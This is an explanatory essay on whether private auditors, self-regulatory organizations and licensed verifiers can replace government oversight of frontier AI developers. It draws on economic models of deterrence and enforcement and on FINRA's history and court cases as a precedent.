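# When industry technical assurance can substitute for state oversight of AI

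## What it means for industry assurance to replace a regulator

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define them by computing power, revenue or spending. In other industries where a company's mistake could kill strangers, a government agency usually checks that the company is careful. For frontier AI, some companies and policy writers would leave much of that checking to private outside auditors, industry associations, or technical systems that prove facts about how a developer trains and runs its models.

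The United States has begun to try a loose version of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company would set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December, the companies agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the year and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

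### The four jobs of a regulator

*What is regulation?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, defines regulation broadly as the use of rules, incentives and penalties to change how people and organizations behave. In practice, a regulator has four jobs.

A regulator sets rules, which may be detailed requirements or broad principles. It finds breaches by demanding reports, inspecting sites and opening investigations. It punishes them by publishing the offender's name, imposing fines or barring the offender from the industry. It also answers to the public. In Britain, ministers and Parliament can call most statutory regulators to account, and courts can overturn a regulator's unlawful decisions.

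Food hygiene shows how a private body can take over one of these jobs without the others. In Britain the Food Standards Agency sets the rules and local councils inspect the kitchens. Suppose a council stopped inspecting, and a restaurant hired a private laboratory to do it. The lab's technician finds a fridge running too warm and records it accurately, perhaps sooner than the council would have. But the technician did not set the temperature limit and cannot close the kitchen, so the owner can ignore the report without consequence. A diner who suspects the lab of going easy on its client has no elected official to complain to.

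The technician's report is an example of assurance, meaning evidence from someone other than the rule-maker that a company or product meets a stated requirement. Assurance by itself does only the second job. A few related terms follow from the same example:

- The lab is a verifier, an outside organization that checks a company against a standard. US bills call a licensed verifier an independent verification organization, or IVO.
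- If the fridge had a sealed thermometer that signed its own readings, each reading would be an attestation: a signed statement, by a person or a machine, that a specific fact holds, in a form others can check.
- A fine, a closure order or a loss of customers would be a sanction, the cost imposed on a company found in breach.
- If the council kept the power to walk in and close the kitchen whenever the private arrangement failed, it would be a public backstop, a state body able to make rules, investigate or punish by itself.

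The September accord looks much like the restaurant's arrangement. The companies keep the first job because they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. The auditor takes the second. As for punishment, Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. He also proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole arrangement. This might grow into some form of public accountability, but a committee with no powers could do little beyond complaining. The timetable is also odd, because companies that keep to it will have hired their auditors before the control standards are due. Without a settled standard, an auditor can describe what a company does but cannot identify a breach.

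The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in 2023 had the same gap. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of them called for third-party oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord gives some detail on who would do the auditing but little on who would hold the companies accountable. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) proposes putting binding enforcement or federal oversight behind the voluntary promises, which amounts to a public backstop.

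### From self-regulation to direct regulation

According to *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), American politicians and industry leaders have moved back and forth between industry-led self-regulation and strict government approval before release. Many of the serious proposals for private oversight fall between these two extremes.

Under voluntary self-regulation, companies or professions agree on standards and police themselves. The Institute for Government's example is the Complementary and Natural Healthcare Council, a private company with some government funding that keeps a register of practitioners. Members must have completed an accredited course and hold insurance. The register is voluntary, so practitioners who dislike the terms can stay off it.

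A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A supervised SRO does this under a government agency. FINRA, the best-known American example, polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Several plans from 2026 would create a similar body for AI.

In another design, the state licenses private verifiers, which then check companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the fullest version for AI. Government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance. Developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would receive a certificate protecting it from tort suits (private claims for damages) over harm that customers cause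 by misusing its models. This protection is the incentive to join, so losing it would be the obvious sanction.

In direct regulation, a public agency does all four jobs. It may punish companies after a breach or require a license before they act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where companies need government permission first.

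| Arrangement | Setting rules | Finding breaches | Punishing them | Answering to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | Private | Private | Private, if anyone does it | Private: no duty to anyone outside |
| Supervised SRO | Private, under an agency's supervision | Private | Private, with an agency behind it | Public, through the agency |
| State-licensed verifiers | Shared: the state sets the terms of the license, verifiers the technical standards | Private | Shared: verifiers withhold certificates, the state and courts do the rest | Public, through the licensing body |
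| Direct regulation | Public | Public, sometimes with hired auditors | Public | Public |

The table simplifies real schemes, but it shows that governments hand over finding breaches more readily than any other job. Even an agency with full powers may pay outsiders to do some of it. Private bodies are responsible for answering to the public only under voluntary self-regulation, where this accountability largely disappears.

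Industry assurance substitutes for a regulator when it does the regulator's job so that the state doesn't have to. It helps to consider each of the regulator's jobs separately. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) can take over most of an agency's daily work and still depend on the agency existing. Punishment can also come without the state, from a gatekeeper, a private party that can shut a company out of a market it needs. Browser makers have this power over the firms that issue security certificates to websites, because a certificate that browsers reject is worthless to the firm's customers.

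### The case for private oversight of AI

Both sides agree that developers know far more about their models than any agency does. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), who generally want public regulation, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information and that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices. They also assume that a regulator is better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

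AI changes so fast that rules for it soon go out of date. Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming around 400 percent more efficient each year while computing also got cheaper, so an expensive capability would cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. Several laws and proposals had identified risky models by thresholds on their features, often the computing power used in training. Developers then began to get large gains from extra training after the main run, in what the industry calls reasoning models. By Ball's account, many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private body that can rewrite its tests in a month has an advantage over an agency that needs a year, provided that it uses this freedom to improve the tests and not just to make them easier.

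Fixed government pay scales and slow hiring also make it hard for an agency to compete for AI researchers. Although this argument is popular and would help his case, Ball does not count hiring among the problems unique to government, because by most accounts the British and American AI Safety Institutes had hired able staff anyway. He puts more weight on budgets. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips, has had support from both parties, but Congress has not given it the funding it needs and its staff work with outdated computer systems. A new state AI regulator could easily be underfunded too, whereas philanthropists and companies would probably fund a private one.

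Ball's last main argument is about capture, in which an overseer serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without corruption, because in a technical field the regulator's staff depend on the companies for information and come to defer to them over time. Ball also worries that other interest groups could capture a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers stand to lose from automation, and a single agency with power over AI would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, which several competing private bodies would not. Ball concedes that these pressures threaten any regulation of almost any technology, and it is hard to see why a private body funded by developers' fees would escape capture by those developers. Competition may protect the public from a lazy monopolist but leave it exposed to verifiers that compete by being lenient. Ball's design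 includes safeguards against this, and whether they work depends heavily on who chooses the verifier.

Some writers go further than Ball and would do without the state's license. A City Journal commentary, for instance, presents self-regulation as the path most likely to produce sensible measures on AI.

### The case against

The academic debate began from nearly the opposite position. In 2023 Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged that self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" against the risks of frontier AI. They proposed three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. These closely match the first three jobs. For compliance they considered voluntary certification, then a supervisory authority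 with the power to fine, then licensing, which they would reserve for the highest-risk activities. They thought voluntary standards could come first and build the expertise and organizations that formal regulation would later need. They also valued private efforts to monitor AI companies, but did not think these could replace a regulator's own view of the industry.

A year later Schuett and colleagues gave three reasons why policymakers should not rely on self-regulation.

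Developers' incentives do not fully match the public interest, so without regulation the market will probably push them to spend too little on safety. A company that expects the winner of a race to take most of the profits may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* also warned in 2024 of a "race to the bottom" without enforceable and uniform standards.

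The harms also fall on outsiders, and they may exceed what the developer could pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. On financial grounds alone, it should spend no more than that to remove the risk, while society would gain from spending up to $10 billion. Any scheme that relies on liability to make developers careful faces this problem, even if courts can take everything the company owns.

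Their remaining reason is that if frontier AI is going to transform society, elected governments ought to have a say in how companies build and release it.

These arguments are strong against voluntary self-regulation but weaker against a supervised SRO or a licensed verifier, because a good design might correct the incentives and make someone other than the victims pay for the harm. Ball agrees that any sound regime must make developers bear a meaningful share of the harms they impose on others. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators and third parties together monitor how developers apply broad principles, while governments urgently build up their own capacity. Skilled private inspection cannot answer the democratic argument, which is about whether a public body has the final say. Ball responds that government should authorize the private bodies and leave the large conflicts of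 interest to legislatures, which would rule out complete substitution on the fourth job.

### Which regulator to compare with

The fair test for a private scheme is whether it does at least as well as the public regulator that could realistically exist. Any private scheme would fall short of a perfect agency with brilliant staff, ample money and no lobbyists. The test applies a principle that Ball borrows from public choice economics, the study of regulators and politicians as people with interests of their own. Under that principle, regulation is judged by what it is likely to achieve, not by what its designers intend.

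The state oversight that could realistically exist depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to a public office. Oversight in the United States is currently much more limited. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for testing new models. Newsday reported that the government would have only 30 days to review a system under this framework. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order gives officials no authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and any regulation would have to come from Congress.

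It is more useful to compare a private scheme with an agency that Congress could plausibly create than with that order. The order would be too easy a test, since almost any competent audit adds something to a review that companies can decline. The agency would have legal powers and some very good staff, but too little money, old equipment and less knowledge than the companies it oversees. Its public accountability would also be imperfect. The Institute for Government found that Parliament had not scrutinized almost a third of British regulators since the 2019 general election. Unlike a voluntary auditor, though, the agency could demand documents from an unwilling developer and fine one that broke the rules.

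Private oversight should be judged as realistically as state oversight. A self-regulatory organization's charter or an auditor's code of ethics describes how oversight is intended to work. To predict how it will work, it is more useful to know who pays the overseer, who can dismiss it, and what a developer loses by ignoring it.

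## When a company obeys rules it could profit from breaking

A developer that ignores its overseer may be able to release earlier or spend less on safety, but it also risks a loss. The usual way to weigh the gain against the risk comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. In Becker's account, people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The essay covers tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as violent crime, and its reasoning also applies to a company deciding whether to skip a safety test.

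### The basic calculation

In Becker's model, the offender keeps the gain from the offense, G, whatever happens later. With probability p, the authorities also convict the offender and impose a punishment that costs f. On average, the offense leaves the offender better off by G − pf. A company that cares only about this average will comply when

p × f ≥ G

The probability p is the chance that an inspector finds a breach and someone then proves it and imposes the penalty. If an auditor finds 60 percent of breaches and the body that enforces the auditor's findings punishes half of those, p is 30 percent.

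Suppose a developer must finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model, but could skip them and release 30 days early. Suppose also that each day on the market is worth $20 million, and that the overseer can fine the company $1 million for each of the 30 days. Skipping the tests would gain the company $600 million, and the fines would total $30 million, or 5 percent of that gain. Even if the overseer caught every breach, the company would come out $570 million ahead.

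If the overseer also takes the model off the market for 90 days, the company loses another $1.8 billion, at $20 million a day, and the whole sanction comes to $1.83 billion. The company then breaks even when p is 600/1,830, or about 33 percent, so the overseer needs to catch and punish only about one breach in three. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain ($ million) | Sanction ($ million) | p needed to deter |
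|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million a day, no suspension | 600 | 30 | Impossible |
| Same fine, 90-day suspension | 600 | 1,830 | 33% |
| Fine rises to $10 million a day | 600 | 2,100 | 29% |
| Suspension falls to 45 days | 600 | 930 | 65% |
| Suspension rises to 180 days | 600 | 3,630 | 17% |
| Head start doubles to 60 days | 1,200 | 1,860 | 65% |
| A day on the market is worth $40 million | 1,200 | 3,630 | 33% |

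The length of the suspension relative to the head start matters most. A few extra weeks of suspension deter more than a tenfold increase in the fine. The value of a day on the market hardly matters, because a higher value raises both the gain from breaking the rule and the cost of the suspension. This helps an overseer, who will rarely know what a day is worth to a developer but would need to know it to set a fine correctly.

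The advantage disappears if a day gained is worth more than a day lost. If the first company to offer a new capability wins customers who stay, each early day might be worth $60 million while a day of suspension still costs $20 million. The gain would be $1.8 billion, and the overseer would have to punish 98 percent of breaches to deter them.

If a company cares only about the average penalty it can expect, halving the probability of punishment (p) and doubling the penalty (f) doesn't change its incentive to obey. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only transfers it. Becker pointed out that if offenders think this way, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. That might appeal to an overseer with a small staff. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, and an overseer's board could refuse to impose a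 long suspension for the same reason. A long suspension would also hurt customers who had built products on the model, and they would lobby against it. Doubling the suspension set by the rules could therefore lower p.

People with judicial experience commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Becker showed that, in this model, the belief holds only for offenders who like risk. Executives who have staked their company on winning a race may well like risk. If so, it makes sense to spend more on inspection than the simple formula suggests.

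### Companies that cannot pay

Large sanctions deter only companies that can pay them, so liability gives a developer worth $100 billion too little reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how much care such a company will take.

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, q(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best choice for society minimizes x + q(x)L. A company with assets y, smaller than L, will instead minimize x + q(x)y if it is neutral about risk and has to pay for any accident it causes. It stops spending once another dollar of care reduces its own expected losses by less than a dollar, even if that dollar would have reduced the victims' expected losses by much more. If y is small enough, the company spends nothing on care.

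The form of liability can reduce this problem. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $60 million security program would halve that chance. The program would spare society $500 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, but it can lose no more than its $10 billion in assets. The program therefore saves it only $50 million, so it skips the program. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing even if an accident happens. If the program is the required care, it removes the developer's entire 1 percent risk of losing $10 billion. That is worth $100 million, so the developer pays for the program.

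This favors schemes built on a stated standard of care, provided that someone can define the standard and tell whether a company met it. But even the negligence rule would fail if the developer had only $5 billion, because escaping liability would then be worth $50 million.

Insurance could cover the harm beyond a company's assets, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. Shavell found that compulsory insurance works when insurers can observe how careful a client is and set the premium accordingly. When they can't, a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets and may take less care than before. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability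 insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need much of the access that an inspector needs.

A company that couldn't pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a large enough penalty for breaking a rule. In the early-release example, the expected penalty has to exceed the $600 million gain, however much harm the untested model could do. A developer worth tens of billions can pay a $1.83 billion penalty. One worth only $1 billion can't, so the overseer would have to punish at least 60 percent of its breaches. Shavell therefore counts direct safety regulation among the remedies for companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause, although the authority has to know which precautions to demand, and a company that obeys still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

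### Why an industry's own enforcer goes easy

So far we have assumed that the overseer wants to catch breaches. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, asked how often a self-regulatory organization would investigate if it cared only about its members' welfare. The members are agents, such as brokers, who handle clients' money and can lie about how an investment turned out.

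Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, give the model specific numbers. In their main case, an investment returns 200 with a probability of 25 percent and 20 otherwise, and only the broker sees which. A dishonest broker can report 20 and keep the other 180. To deter this, the SRO investigates some of the low reports and fines liars, and the client can pay a success fee to a broker who reports a high return. The fee needed to keep the broker honest falls as the SRO investigates more. It is the full 180 with no investigations, about 83 if the SRO investigates 32 percent of low reports, and about 20 if it investigates 67 percent.

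Members therefore profit from a weak enforcer, even though nobody in the model commits fraud, because they collect larger fees for staying honest. The SRO still investigates, because without investigations the fee would be 180 and most clients would take their money elsewhere. Members do best when the investigation rate is 32 percent.

The SRO investigates more when the government can also investigate. In the same example, government investigations cost four times as much as the SRO's, but the government cares about the clients. It decides whether to add investigations after seeing how many the SRO does. If the SRO still investigates only 32 percent of low reports, the government adds its own, clients bear the extra cost, and the members' payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the SRO investigates 67 percent, the government adds none and the members get 11. The SRO therefore chooses the higher rate,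 which DeMarzo and his co-authors describe as "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement".

The SRO will do only as much as the government would have done alone. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the government's cost per investigation from 40 to 55, the rate needed to keep the government away fell from 67 to 54 percent. An underfunded agency would therefore do fewer inspections itself and also get a weaker SRO. The model is also optimistic for AI in one respect, because clients who dislike the terms can leave, which sets a minimum for the SRO's effort. Bystanders harmed when someone uses a badly secured AI model are not clients, so they have no business to withdraw.

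The result also depends on the government seeing how thoroughly the SRO investigates. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considered an SRO that announces a strict policy and can then quietly do less. The government can't rely on the announcement, so it investigates as if the SRO did not exist. Once the SRO expects this, its members gain nothing from paying for a second set of investigations, so it does none, even though it is the cheaper and better-informed enforcer. Van Koten's fairly light remedy is for the state to check that the SRO carries out the policy it announced, and punish it if it doesn't.

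Both versions have some support from laboratory games that Van Koten and Ortmann ran in Prague, partly because field evidence was lacking. Participants played the SRO or the government for money. When the government could see the SRO's choice, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the predicted choices in the final rounds, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. When both sides chose at once, 75 to 85 percent of pairs ended with the government doing all the work. The games show that people can learn to follow the incentives in a payoff table, but they are weak evidence about how an actual SRO behaves when a legislator threatens it.

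### When exposing a breach looks bad

An enforcer may also find a breach and keep quiet about it. Núñez (2001), in *A model of self-regulation*, found that concern for reputation gives a self-regulatory organization "scant incentive" to monitor quality and expose fraud. The public can take an exposed fraud as a sign that the enforcer is vigilant or that its industry is full of fraud.

Suppose a vigilant body catches 80 percent of its members' breaches and a lax one catches 20 percent. The vigilant body's members fear being caught, so they commit only one breach a year, while the lax body's members commit ten. The vigilant body then finds an average of 0.8 breaches a year and the lax body finds two. Someone who knows only that a body has found a breach should guess that it is the lax one. A body that wants to look vigilant would therefore do better to conceal the breaches it finds.

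*Does self-regulation work?* (Lima and Núñez, 2015) tested this on students in Chile, some playing the enforcer and others the public. The enforcers earned more when the public thought they were vigilant. They disclosed 88 percent of the frauds they found when everyone knew that a vigilant enforcer was more likely to find fraud, but 35 percent when everyone knew that a lax one was. When participants didn't know which type was more likely to find fraud, enforcers disclosed 73 percent in the sessions where the vigilant type found more and 50 percent in the others, and their play didn't settle into a consistent pattern. Real enforcers and the public are probably similarly uncertain about which type finds more fraud.

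If private enforcers had a duty to report serious breaches to a public body, they could no longer choose whether to disclose them. Núñez found that adding public regulation to private regulation can strengthen the incentive to monitor. Nuñez (2016) extended the argument to repeated dealings between a self-regulatory organization (SRO) and consumers. In this arrangement, the SRO contributes its knowledge of the industry, and the state gives it an incentive to use that knowledge.

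Customers might punish a careless company by leaving, in addition to any penalty from the SRO. But DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) showed in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that an SRO's investigations can crowd out this reputational penalty, leaving customers worse off. For instance, a customer who would once have left on suspicion might wait for the official finding.

### Self-regulation to forestall a law

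Companies sometimes restrain themselves before any enforcer exists. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers can get a law passed, but organizing to do so takes time and money, so companies can improve their conduct just enough that the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth the effort. As evidence, they found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, led firms to release less toxic waste.

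The public may gain from this, since it gets some improvement without a political fight, but the improvement can be small. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

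A credible threat of law makes AI developers adopt a serious scheme. The scheme then makes the law seem unnecessary, which gives developers less reason to keep the scheme serious. A law that already gives an agency powers to use only if the private scheme fails would be harder to weaken than a bill that supporters have to revive each year.

### Rivals, free riders and the right to leave

An industry that wants to prevent a law has to get its members to share the cost. Suppose six developers could each spend $50 million on a joint safety scheme, and each participant lowers the chance of a law by 15 percentage points. The law would cost each developer $200 million. If all six join, each saves $180 million in expected costs. But a developer's contribution by itself saves it only $30 million, so each prefers to let the others pay and the scheme never starts. If instead legislators would hold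 off only when all six take part, any developer that dropped out would lose the full $180 million saving. A scheme that includes all six can then last, though it is still hard to start because no developer wants to go first.

A company can also join and then resign when the scheme begins to hurt. A voluntary body can't impose a penalty greater than the value of membership, because the member would leave rather than pay. In Ball's scheme, for example, a developer that leaves gives up its protection from tort suits. If that protection is worth $400 million to it, the $1.83 billion sanction in the early-release example is really a $400 million one, and a $600 million breach pays at any rate of detection. Becker's condition then becomes

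p × (the smallest of f, the company's assets and the cost of leaving) ≥ G

Compulsory membership removes this limit almost entirely, because leaving then means giving up the business. A gatekeeper can have a similar effect.

Competition between developers also changes G. In the example, a developer that expects its rivals to wait gains $600 million by releasing early. One that expects them to cheat may gain more, because releasing early would also keep existing customers from leaving for those rivals. If, for example, this raises G to $900 million and the overseer punishes 40 percent of breaches, the expected penalty of $732 million deters only the developer that expects its rivals to wait. The same rules and inspectors could therefore produce an industry in which every company complies or one in which every company cheats, depending on what the companies believe about each other.

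Inspection therefore works partly by reassuring competitors that a company is obeying the rules, which is possible only if they learn the results. A serious rival outside the scheme, for example in another country, undermines this reassurance even if every member is honest.

### Conditions to test

These models yield conditions that one can check against the record of any private scheme:

- The penalties that companies actually suffer, multiplied by the share of breaches that end in one, are at least as large as the gains from breaking the rules. Maximum fines that nobody has ever paid count for little.
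- Companies can afford those penalties, and the overseer can act before a breach does more harm than the company could pay for.
- Companies stay in the scheme after it punishes them.
- The state has the staff and legal power to investigate by itself, and would investigate more than the members would choose to.
- The state can see the private body's inspection records as well as its published policy.
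- The private body must report serious breaches, even when they embarrass it.
- Any insurer that the scheme relies on can observe how careful a company is and charge it accordingly.
- The scheme covers every serious competitor, and each can tell whether the others comply.
- The threat of public enforcement remains after the scheme's first successes.

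## FINRA: compulsory membership, inspection and punishment

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit corporation that polices American broker-dealers, the firms that trade stocks, bonds and other securities for customers and for themselves. It writes rules for them, examines them, fines them and can put them out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, supervises FINRA. Federal law requires nearly every broker-dealer to belong to FINRA, so members can't simply resign to escape a penalty.

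### How a brokers' club became compulsory

Stockbrokers policed themselves long before the SEC existed. The D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling on FINRA's power to expel firms, traces the practice to 1791. That year, New York traders agreed to fourteen rules and barred anyone who broke them from dealing with the rest. By 1817 the organization that became the New York Stock Exchange had a written constitution and could expel members after a hearing. It also fixed minimum commissions, which protected brokers' incomes at their customers' expense.

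After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC and had it supervise the exchanges. But much trading took place elsewhere, through informal networks of dealers, and the SEC was too small to police them. Instead of expanding the agency, Congress passed the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers and dealers form associations that would register with the SEC, write rules, and enforce both those rules and federal securities law against their members. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, had described the same approach for the exchanges. In a passage quoted in an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hope never to use it.

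The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the first such association in 1939, and no competitor ever registered. In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which still uses some of the 1939 rules almost word for word, including the requirement that members observe "high standards of commercial honor". FINRA also generally treats a commission above 5 percent as unreasonable, as the NASD did in the 1940s.

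Congress gave the SEC firm control over self-regulatory organizations' rules before it made membership compulsory. In 1975 it required these organizations to get the SEC's approval before changing a rule, and it let the SEC add to or delete their rules itself. In 1983 it made membership compulsory for virtually all securities traders, although the SEC can grant exemptions.

The Cato essay calls this history the gradual "federalization" of self-regulation and attributes it to gaps between what the private bodies did and what the markets needed. But Congress did not conclude that the SEC should do all the regulating itself. A 1975 Senate report still cited the "sheer ineffectiveness" of wide-scale direct government regulation.

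### Who runs FINRA and who pays for it

The government neither funds FINRA nor chooses its leaders. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. If all 22 vote, the industry governors need at least two public governors to join them for a majority.

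Members fund FINRA entirely through fees and fines, but a broker-dealer that FINRA offends can't switch to a more lenient overseer. FINRA therefore has less reason to be timid than an overseer whose paying clients can leave. Expelling a broker-dealer probably also costs FINRA little revenue, since many of the firm's customers will move to another member.

Fines create the opposite temptation, because FINRA keeps the money it collects from punishing people instead of passing it to the Treasury. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* describes how the money is spent and says that FINRA prioritizes compensation for harmed customers where possible. Publishing the accounts helps, but a member that thinks its fine is excessive still needs to be able to appeal to someone outside FINRA.

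The SEC has to approve every FINRA rule before it takes effect, but Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit one. This could mean that the SEC defers to FINRA, or that FINRA drafts only what it expects the SEC to accept. The second possibility resembles DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, in which a private enforcer does just enough to keep the government from stepping in.

FINRA finds breaches through several sources besides routine examinations of firms. Its computers processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, up from 315 billion in 2020, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. In 2024 its staff also reviewed 75,125 advertisements and sales communications, received 11,908 complaints directly from investors, and sent 1,369 referrals about market abuse to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement. The referrals matter because a private enforcer may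 prefer not to disclose an embarrassing discovery.

### From a routine examination to a bar

Eric Smith's case shows how these parts of FINRA's system work together. Smith founded a company in Michigan in 1998 and ran it as chairman, chief executive and majority owner. One of its subsidiaries was a broker-dealer and FINRA member. Smith never registered with FINRA himself, and maintained that he did not need to as long as others managed the subsidiary's securities business.

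According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Smith v. SEC* (2026), Smith took a growing part in running the subsidiary from 2010 to 2015. Smith managed three bond offerings and instructed the firm's representatives to sell them with documents Smith had prepared. The documents for the last offering contained false or misleading statements about the parent company's finances and prospects. Four investors put in $130,000.

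A routine FINRA examination and complaints from investors exposed the scheme. FINRA's enforcement department filed a complaint, and after a disciplinary proceeding FINRA ruled against Smith on every count. It ordered Smith to repay the $130,000 and barred Smith from associating with any member firm.

The bar from the industry was the main deterrent. Repaying $130,000 only cancels the gain, so if that were the whole penalty, the fraud would be profitable on average unless FINRA caught and punished every case. The bar adds a loss that could be many times larger for someone who wants to keep working in the industry.

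A defendant in an ordinary FINRA case can appeal several times, first to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that can reduce, increase or cancel a penalty. FINRA does not actively enforce a sanction during this appeal, according to its *National Adjudicatory Council*. FINRA's board may review the result. The defendant can then appeal to the SEC, which examines the record for itself and decides whether the conduct took place, whether it broke the rules and whether the punishment fits. The next appeal is to a federal appeals court. The SEC upheld Smith's penalties in August 2024, and the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2026, about eleven years after the events.

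Smith argued in court that FINRA, a private body, had no right to discipline a person who had never joined it. The judges rejected this because the statute covers "persons associated with" a member, including anyone who controls one. Without that clause, an owner could direct a licensed subsidiary without being subject to FINRA discipline.

Yet FINRA could not have collected the money by itself, because it has no power to enforce a penalty in federal court if the offender refuses to pay. It relies on the SEC for that. A firm that hopes to stay in business has good reason to pay voluntarily, but a person FINRA has already barred has much less reason to.

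Smith also claimed a right to a jury trial, an objection that may cause FINRA more trouble. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant in an SEC case had that right. Smith had not raised the claim with the SEC, so the Sixth Circuit could not decide it. The majority nevertheless wrote that Smith "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). One judge asked whether Congress can make brokers give up that right as a condition of doing business. Another thought the court should not have commented on a question it couldn't decide. If a later court sides with defendants, FINRA may have to leave some of its most serious cases to the SEC and the courts.

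### Why FINRA cannot expel a firm by itself

Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City, ran into financial difficulty in 2018. It partly blamed an SEC lawsuit that ended in a $12 million penalty for what a court called "illegal conduct on a massive scale". Alpine then raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. Customers complained to FINRA, which charged the firm in August 2019.

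In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that the new monthly fee was unreasonable and that Alpine's combined charges often exceeded 10 percent of a trade. It also found that Alpine had seized customers' securities and withdrawn more than $600,000 without authorization to pay an affiliate. According to FINRA, most customers did not know about the fee or that Alpine was taking their cash and securities to cover it. The panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to repay customers about $2.3 million and stop charging the excessive fees.

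Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold but left the order about fees in force. In April 2023 FINRA alleged that Alpine had violated that order more than 35,000 times and collected more than $4 million, and it began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm. In such a proceeding, the hearing takes place within about ten days of notice, any internal appeal is at FINRA's discretion, and an expulsion takes effect immediately. Alpine had already sued, claiming that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional, and now asked the courts to halt the proceeding.

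In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit gave Alpine part of what it wanted. The court began with the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that a private body may exercise regulatory power only as an aid to a government agency that can approve, reject or change its decisions. FINRA usually meets this requirement because the SEC can review a case afresh and change the outcome.

A broker-dealer can't trade unless it belongs to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, so expulsion amounts to a legal ban from the industry. If the expulsion was expedited, the SEC could review it only after it had taken effect, by which time the firm might have closed. The SEC had taken more than two years to decide an appeal in another case.

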